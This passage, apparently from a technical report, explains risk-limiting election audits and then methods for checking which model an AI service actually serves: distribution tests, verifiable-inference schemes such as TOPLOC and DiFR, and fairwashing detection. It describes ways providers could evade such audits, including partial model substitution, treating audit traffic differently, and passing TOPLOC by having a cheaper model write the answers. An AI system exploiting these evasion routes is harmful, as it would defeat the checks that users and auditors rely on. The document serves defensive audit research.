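Paper ballots allow a check without any cryptography. Officials can usually confirm the result from a random sample instead of counting every ballot by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the original result. Colorado has routinely run these audits statewide since 2017.

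The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever caused the error. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final outcome is wrong. A 5% risk limit means that if the reported winner lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result. If the reported winner did win, the only harm the audit can do is waste time.

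*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) presents the method that Stark (2022) calls the simplest and most widely tried. Suppose the reported result of a two-candidate race is 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. They multiply the number by 1.10, which is twice the winner's reported share, for every ballot that favours the reported winner, and by 0.90 for every ballot that favours the loser. They stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

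To see why this works, suppose the election was really a tie. Both kinds of ballot are then equally likely, and the average of 1.10 and 0.90 is 1, so the number does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, which is the 5% risk limit. BRAVO assumes a tie because that is the wrong outcome hardest to tell apart from the reported one. If the reported winner lost by a clear margin, the number is even less likely to reach 20.

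When the reported result is right, ballots for the winner come up slightly more often and the number tends to rise. The auditors could finish after 32 ballots if every one was for the winner, but they will normally need far more. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) approximates the expected number of ballots as 2 ln(1/α) / m², where α is the risk limit and m is the margin. With α = 0.05 and m = 0.10, this is about 600. Halving the margin to five points quadruples it to about 2,400.

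The number of ballots cast does not appear in this formula either, so a larger election does not by itself require a larger random sample. In the 2008 presidential election, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed his win there with roughly 97 ballots. Across 255 state-level presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman, Stark and Yates found a median expected sample of 307 ballots per state.

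The 600 ballots are an average, and a sample of that size finishes the job only a little more than half the time. Officials who want a roughly 90% chance of avoiding a second round need two to four times as many. Ottoboni and colleagues ran simulations of a closely related method, in which auditors in effect toss a weighted coin for each ballot to decide whether to examine it. Converted into ballots, their sampling rates for a 5% risk limit and a 90% chance of finishing with the first sample are approximately:

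| Margin | 100,000 ballots cast | 1 million ballots cast | 10 million ballots cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 points | 30,000 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 point | 62,000 | 142,000 | 166,000 |

The size of the electorate matters only in close races, where the sample becomes a large share of all the ballots. In a small, very close election, a full hand count may be simpler.

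BRAVO also depends on the reported shares being roughly right. *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) considers an election with 50,000 ballots in which the winner's true share is 60% but the reported share is 70%. BRAVO would very probably lead to a full recount even though the right candidate won. The ballots fit a 70% share so badly that the auditors' number tends to fall. If the reported share had been 60%, the auditors would have needed about 119 ballots on average at a 10% risk limit.

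Real audits lose some efficiency because officials fetch ballots in batches. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the test statistic passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but drops below it again by the end of that batch. Auditors who check the totals only after each batch of 20 have to continue to the 80th ballot. The paper's own stopping rules need a first sample roughly half as large as BRAVO needs when it is applied only at the end of each batch.

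### Comparing ballots with the machine's reading

Auditors need much smaller samples if the voting system reports how it read each ballot. They can then compare each ballot they draw with the machine's reading of it, which is called a comparison audit. For a winner with 52% of the vote and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark expect a method similar to BRAVO to require 3,860 ballots. Under their rule for comparison audits, 120 ballots would be enough if the auditors found no discrepancies and every ballot had a valid vote.

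Publishing the machine's reading of every ballot threatens secrecy. American ballots often include many contests, so a vote buyer can tell a voter to fill in the minor ones in an unusual pattern, then look for that pattern in the published data. In November 2020, Inyo County, California, tried to solve this by publishing the ballots encrypted with ElectionGuard, with proof that they added up to the announced totals, and decrypting only the ones drawn for the audit. A voter under pressure could then claim that the ballot with the pattern was not among those decrypted.

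In any kind of audit, nobody should be able to predict which ballots will be sampled. Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice 20 times at a public ceremony and enter the results into a program that uses the hash function SHA-256 to pick the ballots. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same list. If insiders knew the dice rolls before the ballots were in a fixed order, they could arrange for the audit to find only ballots that supported a false result. Observers also have to be in the room, because nobody can tell from the published list whether officials fetched the right ballots.

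### Keeping the paper trustworthy

A risk-limiting audit checks the announced result against the paper ballots. If somebody has removed, added or altered ballots, the audit may confirm the wrong winner, and the risk limit no longer holds. Lindeman and Stark say that without good evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater". They want officials to do a compliance audit first, to establish that staff followed the procedures for protecting the ballots. Officials also need a manifest, which lists how many ballots each box or bag contains, and should check that its total matches the number of votes in the results.

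The paper record must also show what voters wanted. Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark themselves. When a machine prints the record, voters may not read it. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't check, auditors will later accept the false record. Rivest still counts such systems as software-independent, assuming that enough voters look at the printout, and suggests more voter education if they don't.

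### Settling disputes

Detecting a problem is of limited use if the person who found it cannot convince others. Errors in the count are the easiest to prove, because anyone can run a verifier on the published record. A voter whose confirmation code is missing from the record can show a printed slip, although officials would need a way to rule out a forgery.

Challenges are harder to judge. Suppose a voter chooses Garcia on a touchscreen, challenges the ballot and finds it contains a vote for Jones. The voter knows something went wrong, but officials cannot tell, because somebody who touched the wrong name or wanted to discredit the election would make the same complaint. Rivest accepts that some misbehaviour may leave no tangible proof, and requires only that people can detect and report it. Dzieduszycka-Suinat and colleagues list dispute resolution among the limitations of existing end-to-end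 systems.

ElectionGuard lets officials print ballots with every possible choice already encrypted. Anybody can challenge an unused ballot to see whether its codes stand for the right candidates. This check doesn't depend on what any voter claims to have chosen, so a wrong code is evidence against whoever prepared the ballots. Hand-marked ballots read by a scanner also help, because officials can compare the voter's marks with the scanner's reading.

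Rivest and Wack call a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. Paper ballots allow this if the law accepts them as the official record, because a full hand count then decides who won. If the law lets officials use the paper only to detect errors, they have to hold the election again.

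## Testing a model's identity from its answers

Users of an AI service can send it questions and compare its answers with those of the model the provider claims to serve. Two answers to the same question usually differ even if the same model wrote both, so a single odd answer doesn't prove that the provider is serving a different model. The tester has to use statistics to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every possible answer.

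### False alarms and power

In an invented example, the genuine model returns 7 half the time when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and a cheaper model returns 7 30% of the time. A tester sends this prompt to a service 100 times, having decided in advance to flag the service if 41 or fewer of the answers are 7.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the service runs the genuine model. If it does, the count will usually be near 50, but by chance it will be 41 or lower in about 4% of tests, which is the false-alarm rate. If the service runs the cheaper model for every request, the count will be 41 or lower in about 99% of tests, which is the test's power against full substitution.

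The test is less likely to detect a substitution if the provider sends only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends one request in ten, 7 comes up 48% of the time, and the same test flags the service in only about 10% of cases. The tester would need more than 5,000 requests to detect this partial substitution 90% of the time.

Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than passing a risk-limiting election audit, in which officials assume that the reported winner lost and count more ballots if the sample is too small to show otherwise. People testing a model's identity instead assume that the provider is honest, so too small a sample usually leads to a pass.

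### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for ordinary text. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the tester cannot compare how often each one appears. The test instead measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. If every word were one token, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" would match at four of five positions.

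Write s(R,R) for the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, s(A,A) for two answers from the service, and s(R,A) for one of each. The test statistic is

s(R,R) + s(A,A) − 2 s(R,A).

If one model wrote all the answers, the mixed pairs are as similar as the others and the result is close to zero. If two models wrote them, the mixed pairs are usually less similar and the result is larger. Statisticians call this result the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. To learn how large the MMD can get by chance, the tester computes it many times between two sets of genuine answers, then sets the threshold at a value that only 5% of those results exceed.

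In trials with five open models, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia text to continue. They collected ten answers to each prompt, with a limit of 50 tokens per answer. The test's median power was 77.4% against copies they had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden pattern in text that lets a provider recognise it as its own). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When they substituted a different model, power was 100% except between some Llama models. For example, it was 75% between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

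Fine-tuning a model on computer code also changed its continuations of Wikipedia text enough for the test to detect the fine-tuning more than half the time. This suggests that a tester can sometimes detect a change without knowing what the provider altered. Not every change will show up on unrelated prompts, though. Lu and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals hardly affected its behaviour on coding tasks.

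### The survey of Llama services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, which are addresses where customers' programs send requests for a particular model. Each endpoint was run by one of nine companies and offered one of four Llama models. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, set the false-alarm rate at 1%, and repeated each test ten times. An endpoint failed if at least half of the repetitions flagged it.

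Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. Percy Liang, one of the authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no tested company saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so other researchers could repeat the work cheaply.

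Some differences were large. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. However, the test cannot identify the cause. Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which could result from a change in either the sampling software or the weights. A failed test also doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate.

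### Quantized copies and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several identity tests on the substitutions that would tempt a provider most, because they save money and change little. Simple methods did badly:

- Asking a model what it is produced, at best, the name of its family and developer. Questions about its size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make it claim to be something else.
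- A classifier trained to recognise each model's style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, according to earlier research. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

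The MMD test did better in some cases, but not against small or partial changes. For smaller models, it detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time even when the copy generated every answer, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues had reported. For larger models, it detected full substitution, but when the 8-bit copy generated only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that used only the original model.

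*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to get more information from each request. The tester sends each prompt to the service only once, which allows a wide range of ordinary questions, and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the genuine model. The tester then uses the local copy to score all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every possible token from most to least probable, and the tester records the rank of the token that appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero.

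The tester then looks at where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the service runs the genuine model, every place is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of the service's answers should fall in the lowest tenth, ten in the next tenth, and so on. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far the actual places depart from this even spread.

To summarise the results, Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over all levels of substitution, from none of the answers to all of them. Both tests had 100 requests to the service:

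| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit copy | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit copy | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit copy | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.04 |

False alarms alone would produce a figure of 0.05, so neither test was much use against 8-bit copies. Both were far better at detecting a hidden system prompt that weakened the model's safety training. The rank-based test's average power was at least 0.86 for every such prompt. Detecting these prompts matters more to a safety auditor than detecting a small loss of precision.

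Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. The rank-based test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, and the MMD test gave similar results. The results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged in every trial and the rank-based test in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so almost none matched the reference. Once the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

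### Honest providers with different settings

The missing space was harmless but looked like a substitution. Sampling settings cause the same problem more often. Providers choose their own temperature and may exclude improbable tokens or penalize repeated ones. Some add a default system prompt. Providers often don't document these choices, all of which change the distribution of answers without changing the weights.

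In the invented example, suppose an honest provider runs the genuine model at a higher temperature, so that 7 comes up 40% of the time instead of 50%. The tester's rule would flag this provider in about 62% of tests. Lowering the threshold from 41 sevens to 31 would cut this false-alarm rate to about 4%. But the test would then detect full substitution only about 63% of the time, down from 99%, and would almost never catch a provider that swaps one request in ten.

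*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is designed around the null hypothesis that the service runs the genuine model under any one of a range of legitimate settings. The range covers between 16 and 19 combinations of temperature, penalties, precision and other settings. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues accepted two levels of precision.

They rely on a difference between the two kinds of change. A setting such as temperature shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to write. The test has three steps:

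1. A local copy of the genuine model computes how surprising it finds each answer. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The tester adds this up over the answer, subtracts the total that the model would expect, and divides by the standard deviation. A typical answer scores near zero, and a score above 3 is rare.
2. The tester looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, and recomputes every score at that temperature. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause.
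3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

To set the threshold, the tester generates genuine answers under each legitimate combination of settings and finds the count that batches of these answers exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200 in the main experiments.

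Mei and colleagues tried the test on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. They classed 26 endpoints as plain and honest, and the highest false-alarm rate at any of them was 6.9%. That figure depends partly on trusting the providers, because the main evidence that these endpoints were honest was the providers' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting.

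To measure power, the researchers mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper or older models, in 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute and type of request. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of them, and the median was 0.99. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. With short answers, the power against it was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on who served it, and doubling the number of requests raised these figures to 0.62 and 0.71. With long answers from the developer's own platform, power was zero at 10% substitution, and more requests did not help. This gap is important because an old version served under a new version's name is one of the most likely mismatches in practice.

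Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD and rank-based tests and calibrated them on the same range of legitimate settings. On short answers, neither test ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The MMD test had only two answers per prompt in this comparison, but in a separate check with the original ten it still had no power against the two substitutes they tried, even at 25% substitution. These results come from the developers of a competing test, but they fit the example above, in which a threshold set to accept every legitimate setting makes other changes hard to detect.

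The test's results depend on which settings are counted as legitimate. When the researchers left out the penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits, apparently because it applies such a penalty. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, which was outside the range, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Lower-precision weights were inside the range, and endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know whether the right model answered, but an auditor who examined the full-precision model may need to define the legitimate settings more narrowly.

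### What the tester needs

The tests above work best for open models, because the tester can run a trusted copy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses a trusted endpoint as the reference instead. In its test, IRIS, the tester asks for random numbers or short random strings and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns in each model's answers. The tester runs a small pilot to estimate how many requests the real test will need.

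| Test | Trusted reference | Requests to the service | Other work for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Genuine answers, usually from a local copy | 200 to 250 | About as many genuine answers for each accepted version |
| Zhu and colleagues | Local copy of the weights | 100 | 10,000 genuine answers |
| Mei and colleagues | Local copy of the weights | 200 | Two to eight minutes of scoring on one graphics processor, after calibration |
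| Zhang and colleagues | Trusted endpoint | Set by the pilot | Sample answers from each likely substitute |

Mei and colleagues paid less than 16 cents in charges per audit. But running a local copy of a large model is harder for most customers, so a third party would probably have to do the testing for them.

Some providers also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token it wrote. Cai and colleagues consider these much better evidence than text, because even quantization changes them. The probabilities also vary slightly between processors and versions of the serving software, but limited access is a bigger obstacle. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Together and Cohere for only one, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock for none. Rerunning requests and checking for identical answers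 is difficult too. Cai and colleagues got no exact matches between commercial services and their own copies on 100 prompts, even with random sampling switched off.

### Closed models

Outsiders do not have the weights of closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, but they can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* applies this approach to 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers with the typical answers of many known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The study identified 17 such resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, so some published findings about well-known models may describe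 other models.

If a reseller's service scores lower than the official one, that shows only that it does not reproduce the official service. The result is evidence of substitution only if the answers also match those of a particular other model, and even then it does not show what the operator intended. A reseller that passes the test could still switch models the next day.

IRIS worked well on closed and open commercial models when the two models being compared differed enough. With 30% substitution, its average power was 0.85 and its false-alarm rate was 0.017. However, when Zhang and colleagues compared providers that all claimed to serve the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. A customer who received that result could not tell whether the provider had broken a promise.

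These tests don't let outsiders check the developer of a closed model, because the official API is both the reference and the service being tested. Outsiders can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, which Gao and colleagues propose as a way to spot unannounced changes. If the earlier answers date from the audit, a difference suggests that something has changed since then. But this works only if someone saved enough answers at the time, and it can't establish that the API was serving the audited model then.

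### Official interfaces and what users see

All these tests assume that the tester gets the same service as everyone else, but a provider may treat test traffic differently. The service may also differ between products, and most published test results come from APIs, while most people use chatbots through a website or an app.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from the API with answers from the chat website. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes, within seconds of each other. They used fresh accounts with personalisation off, and turned off web search or, with Gemini, asked the model not to use it. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and more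 consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between two successive GPT versions tested through the API. Some rankings also changed. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly below it on the website.

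Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers less consistent, much like the website's, but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the temperature and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either. The researchers cannot confirm that the website and the API used the same weights, so the gap could come from a different model or from the software around it. An auditor who tests only the API has no good way to tell which findings apply to chatbot users.

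Regulators have a similar problem when a company gives them a special interface for audits. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, later revised) studies "fairwashing", in which a platform gives fair answers to the auditor and unfair ones to its users. The paper proves that an auditor who sees only the audit interface cannot detect this if the answers there meet the fairness standard. Sending more requests does not help, because the auditor only learns more about the audit interface.

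One proposed solution is to compare the answers from the audit interface with those users see. A simulation used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Women got the favourable prediction only 24% as often as men, well below the 80% the fairness standard required. On the audit interface, the platform changed about a third of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones, which was enough to pass.

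The auditor then checked some of the results against the user interface. The audit interface had a field for gender, but users entered only a name, so the auditor inferred gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses cause some mismatches even if the platform is honest, so the test flags the platform only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain. The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 requests for this comparison. With about 340, detection was practically certain, but fewer requests remained for measuring fairness. The auditor must estimate the error rate from independent sources such as a census, because a platform that supplied the figure could overstate it to hide the manipulation.

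Private knowledge of the right answers can help an auditor who cannot see the user interface. For example, an auditor of a content filter could collect posts that any acceptable filter must allow. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method fails if the platform knows which examples the auditor holds, because the platform can then choose answers that look both accurate and fair. If the examples stay private, the platform risks giving answers that contradict them, which limits how much unfairness it can hide.

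In some real cases, official data differed from users' experience, although these cases do not establish an intent to deceive. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues mention inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to researchers, and a dispute over whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded what two test accounts saw during two election periods. They looked up the same posts through the interfaces that TikTok and Meta provide for research under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They concluded that neither interface is good enough for meaningful independent audits.

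*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* recommends that the law give auditors access to the interfaces the public uses, because the Digital Services Act and the EU's AI Act concentrate on dedicated interfaces. Researchers outside government may have trouble getting such access. Wang and colleagues relied on automated questioning in their study, and they warn that chatbot providers' terms of service may forbid it.

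## Recomputing a random sample of answers

Testers who see only a service's answers have trouble detecting quantized copies and partial substitution. A provider that keeps records can offer a more direct check, in which someone who has the claimed model reruns it on a recorded request and compares the output with the recorded answer. Rerunning every request would take a lot of computation, so the published schemes check a random sample, much as a risk-limiting audit checks a sample of ballots.

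### Record, commit, draw and rerun

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system of this kind. They designed it for a provider that fears intruders have taken over the machines running its model and are smuggling out the weights inside ordinary answers. The same check can reveal a substituted model or a fault, because these also change the answers. It has four steps:

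1. A server between the users and the model records every request and answer, along with the versions of the model and code and the random seed, a number from which the software derives all its random draws.
2. The provider commits to the record. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in stages until a single hash covers them all.
3. An isolated verification server secretly draws a random sample of entries and reruns them on a trusted copy of the model.
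4. Staff investigate if the recorded answers differ from the recomputed ones by more than a set threshold.

The provider has to commit to its entries before anyone draws the sample, or it could correct only the sampled ones. *SciCheck* (2026), which applies the idea to training runs, chooses the sample using randomness that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger.

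The sample comes from real traffic, so the provider has no test questions to recognise and treat differently. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model needs a separate pass for every token it writes. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can feed in the request and answer together and get the model's probabilities at every position in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a model typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times faster this way.

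The verifier judges each recorded token given the recorded text before it. If the verifier instead let the model write a new answer, one different word early on could change everything after it.

### Why the same request can give different tokens

A recomputed answer can differ from the original even when the model is the same. If the difference comes from random sampling of tokens, a recorded seed lets the verifier repeat the same draws. Differences caused by small variations in arithmetic are harder to remove.

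Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of chips. It also depends on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch, which changes from moment to moment.

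Recomputing answers is also harder for many large models, which send each token to only a few groups of weights, known as experts. Experts have limited capacity, so other people's requests in the same batch can affect which experts process a token.

The differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's API and found that the answers diverged at only a few positions.

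One remedy is to make the computation deterministic. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that software can do the arithmetic in the same order regardless of batch size. A verifier can then require its recomputed answer to match the provider's exactly, but only if it uses the same model, software and type of chip as the provider. Many providers use several types of chip and their own software.

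The verifier can instead set a tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ from each other, and accept differences up to that size. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences in logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token, and added them up over three tokens. Running the same model with different batch sizes gave a total of at most 10.9. The smallest total for any altered model was 471, for a Llama model after a single step of fine-tuning on one example. For 8-bit copies, the total was at least 3,499. However, the honest runs differed only in batch size, and different types of chip could add more variation.

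### TOPLOC

Storing all of a model's internal numbers for later comparison would take too much space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that for Llama 3.1 70B, saving just the last layer's output for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes. Their method, developed at the company Prime Intellect, stores less than a thousandth of this.

The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token. Rounding errors mostly affect the small ones, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. To avoid storing their positions, it treats each position and value as a point on a graph and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. It then stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and one more number needed for decoding. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

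The verifier runs the claimed model over the recorded text, takes the 128 largest numbers from that run, and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. Each value has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The answer fails if too many exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by an average of more than 10 or a median of more than 8, on a scale that goes up to 127. When Ong and colleagues reran honest answers on different GPUs, at least 108 of the 128 exponents matched and the average mantissa difference never exceeded 6.3.

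| What differed between provider and verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | Every answer passed |
| Software for the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to each other | Every answer passed |
| Model (four models, 2,000 prompts) | Every answer failed |
| Hidden system prompt, such as one that advertised a vitamin supplement | Every answer failed |
| Provider used 16-bit numbers, verifier 32-bit | Every answer failed |
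| Provider used 32-bit numbers, verifier 16-bit | Every answer passed |

The test therefore missed no unauthorised changes and raised no false alarms. (The last row is harmless because the provider used more precision than it claimed.) However, these were fairly easy cases. Ong and colleagues report that 8-bit computation differs from 16-bit by only a small margin, and may be detectable only when both sides use the same hardware and attention software. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect quantization. The stored data seems to contain enough information, though, because a classifier they trained on it could detect 4-bit copies from a handful of tokens.

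A more basic limitation is that TOPLOC shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could pass by having a cheaper model write the answer and then running the claimed model over the finished text. They estimate that this second step can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text with the claimed model.

### Checking the choice of words

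Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with Token-DiFR, a method that checks the random draw itself. It relies on a sampling procedure common in serving software, which adds a random number to each token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can generate the same random numbers.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is about to name a painkiller. The model gives "aspirin" a logit of 5.0 and "ibuprofen" 4.6, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.2 and 0.9. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 5.2 and 5.5, so the model should choose "ibuprofen". A verifier whose logits differ by a few hundredths will get the same word. The token scores zero if the recorded word is "ibuprofen" and 0.3, the gap between the two totals, if it is "aspirin". The verifier averages these scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

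When both sides ran the same model with the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. This leaves a dishonest provider little freedom. When a provider adjusted its temperature to hide quantization, Token-DiFR still detected the quantization reliably, while a simpler test that ignored the seed did little better than chance.

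Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered setup looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with honest answers from two types of GPU:

| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
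|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results from earlier tokens | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change. Karvonen and colleagues say a few thousand tokens are also enough to detect 8-bit weights, which the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues could barely detect.

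Token-DiFR needs this many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. Thousands of tokens usually span a batch of answers, so users cannot use this method to verify one particular answer. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers, as TOPLOC does, and detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. Like TOPLOC, it cannot check who chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both DiFR methods where the stakes are highest.

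They also had to decide which differences count as honest. A widely used program from the company Hugging Face ran the genuine Qwen weights but differed from the reference about as much as a setup with 8-bit storage. They left it out of their main set of honest runs and argue that users should decide whether to accept such differences.

Testers can already use Token-DiFR on open models without knowing the seed if they switch off random sampling. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though an older chat template and system prompt probably explained much of the difference at Cerebras and DeepInfra. These results cover only requests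 without random sampling, so a dishonest provider could still serve a worse model for all other requests.

### AFTUNE and closed models

All these methods require the verifier to have the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which does the recomputation on the provider's premises, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. The customer learns only whether the check succeeded.

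TEEs usually have too little memory for a large model. The one in the experiments had 16 gigabytes. AFTUNE therefore divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers and checks them separately:

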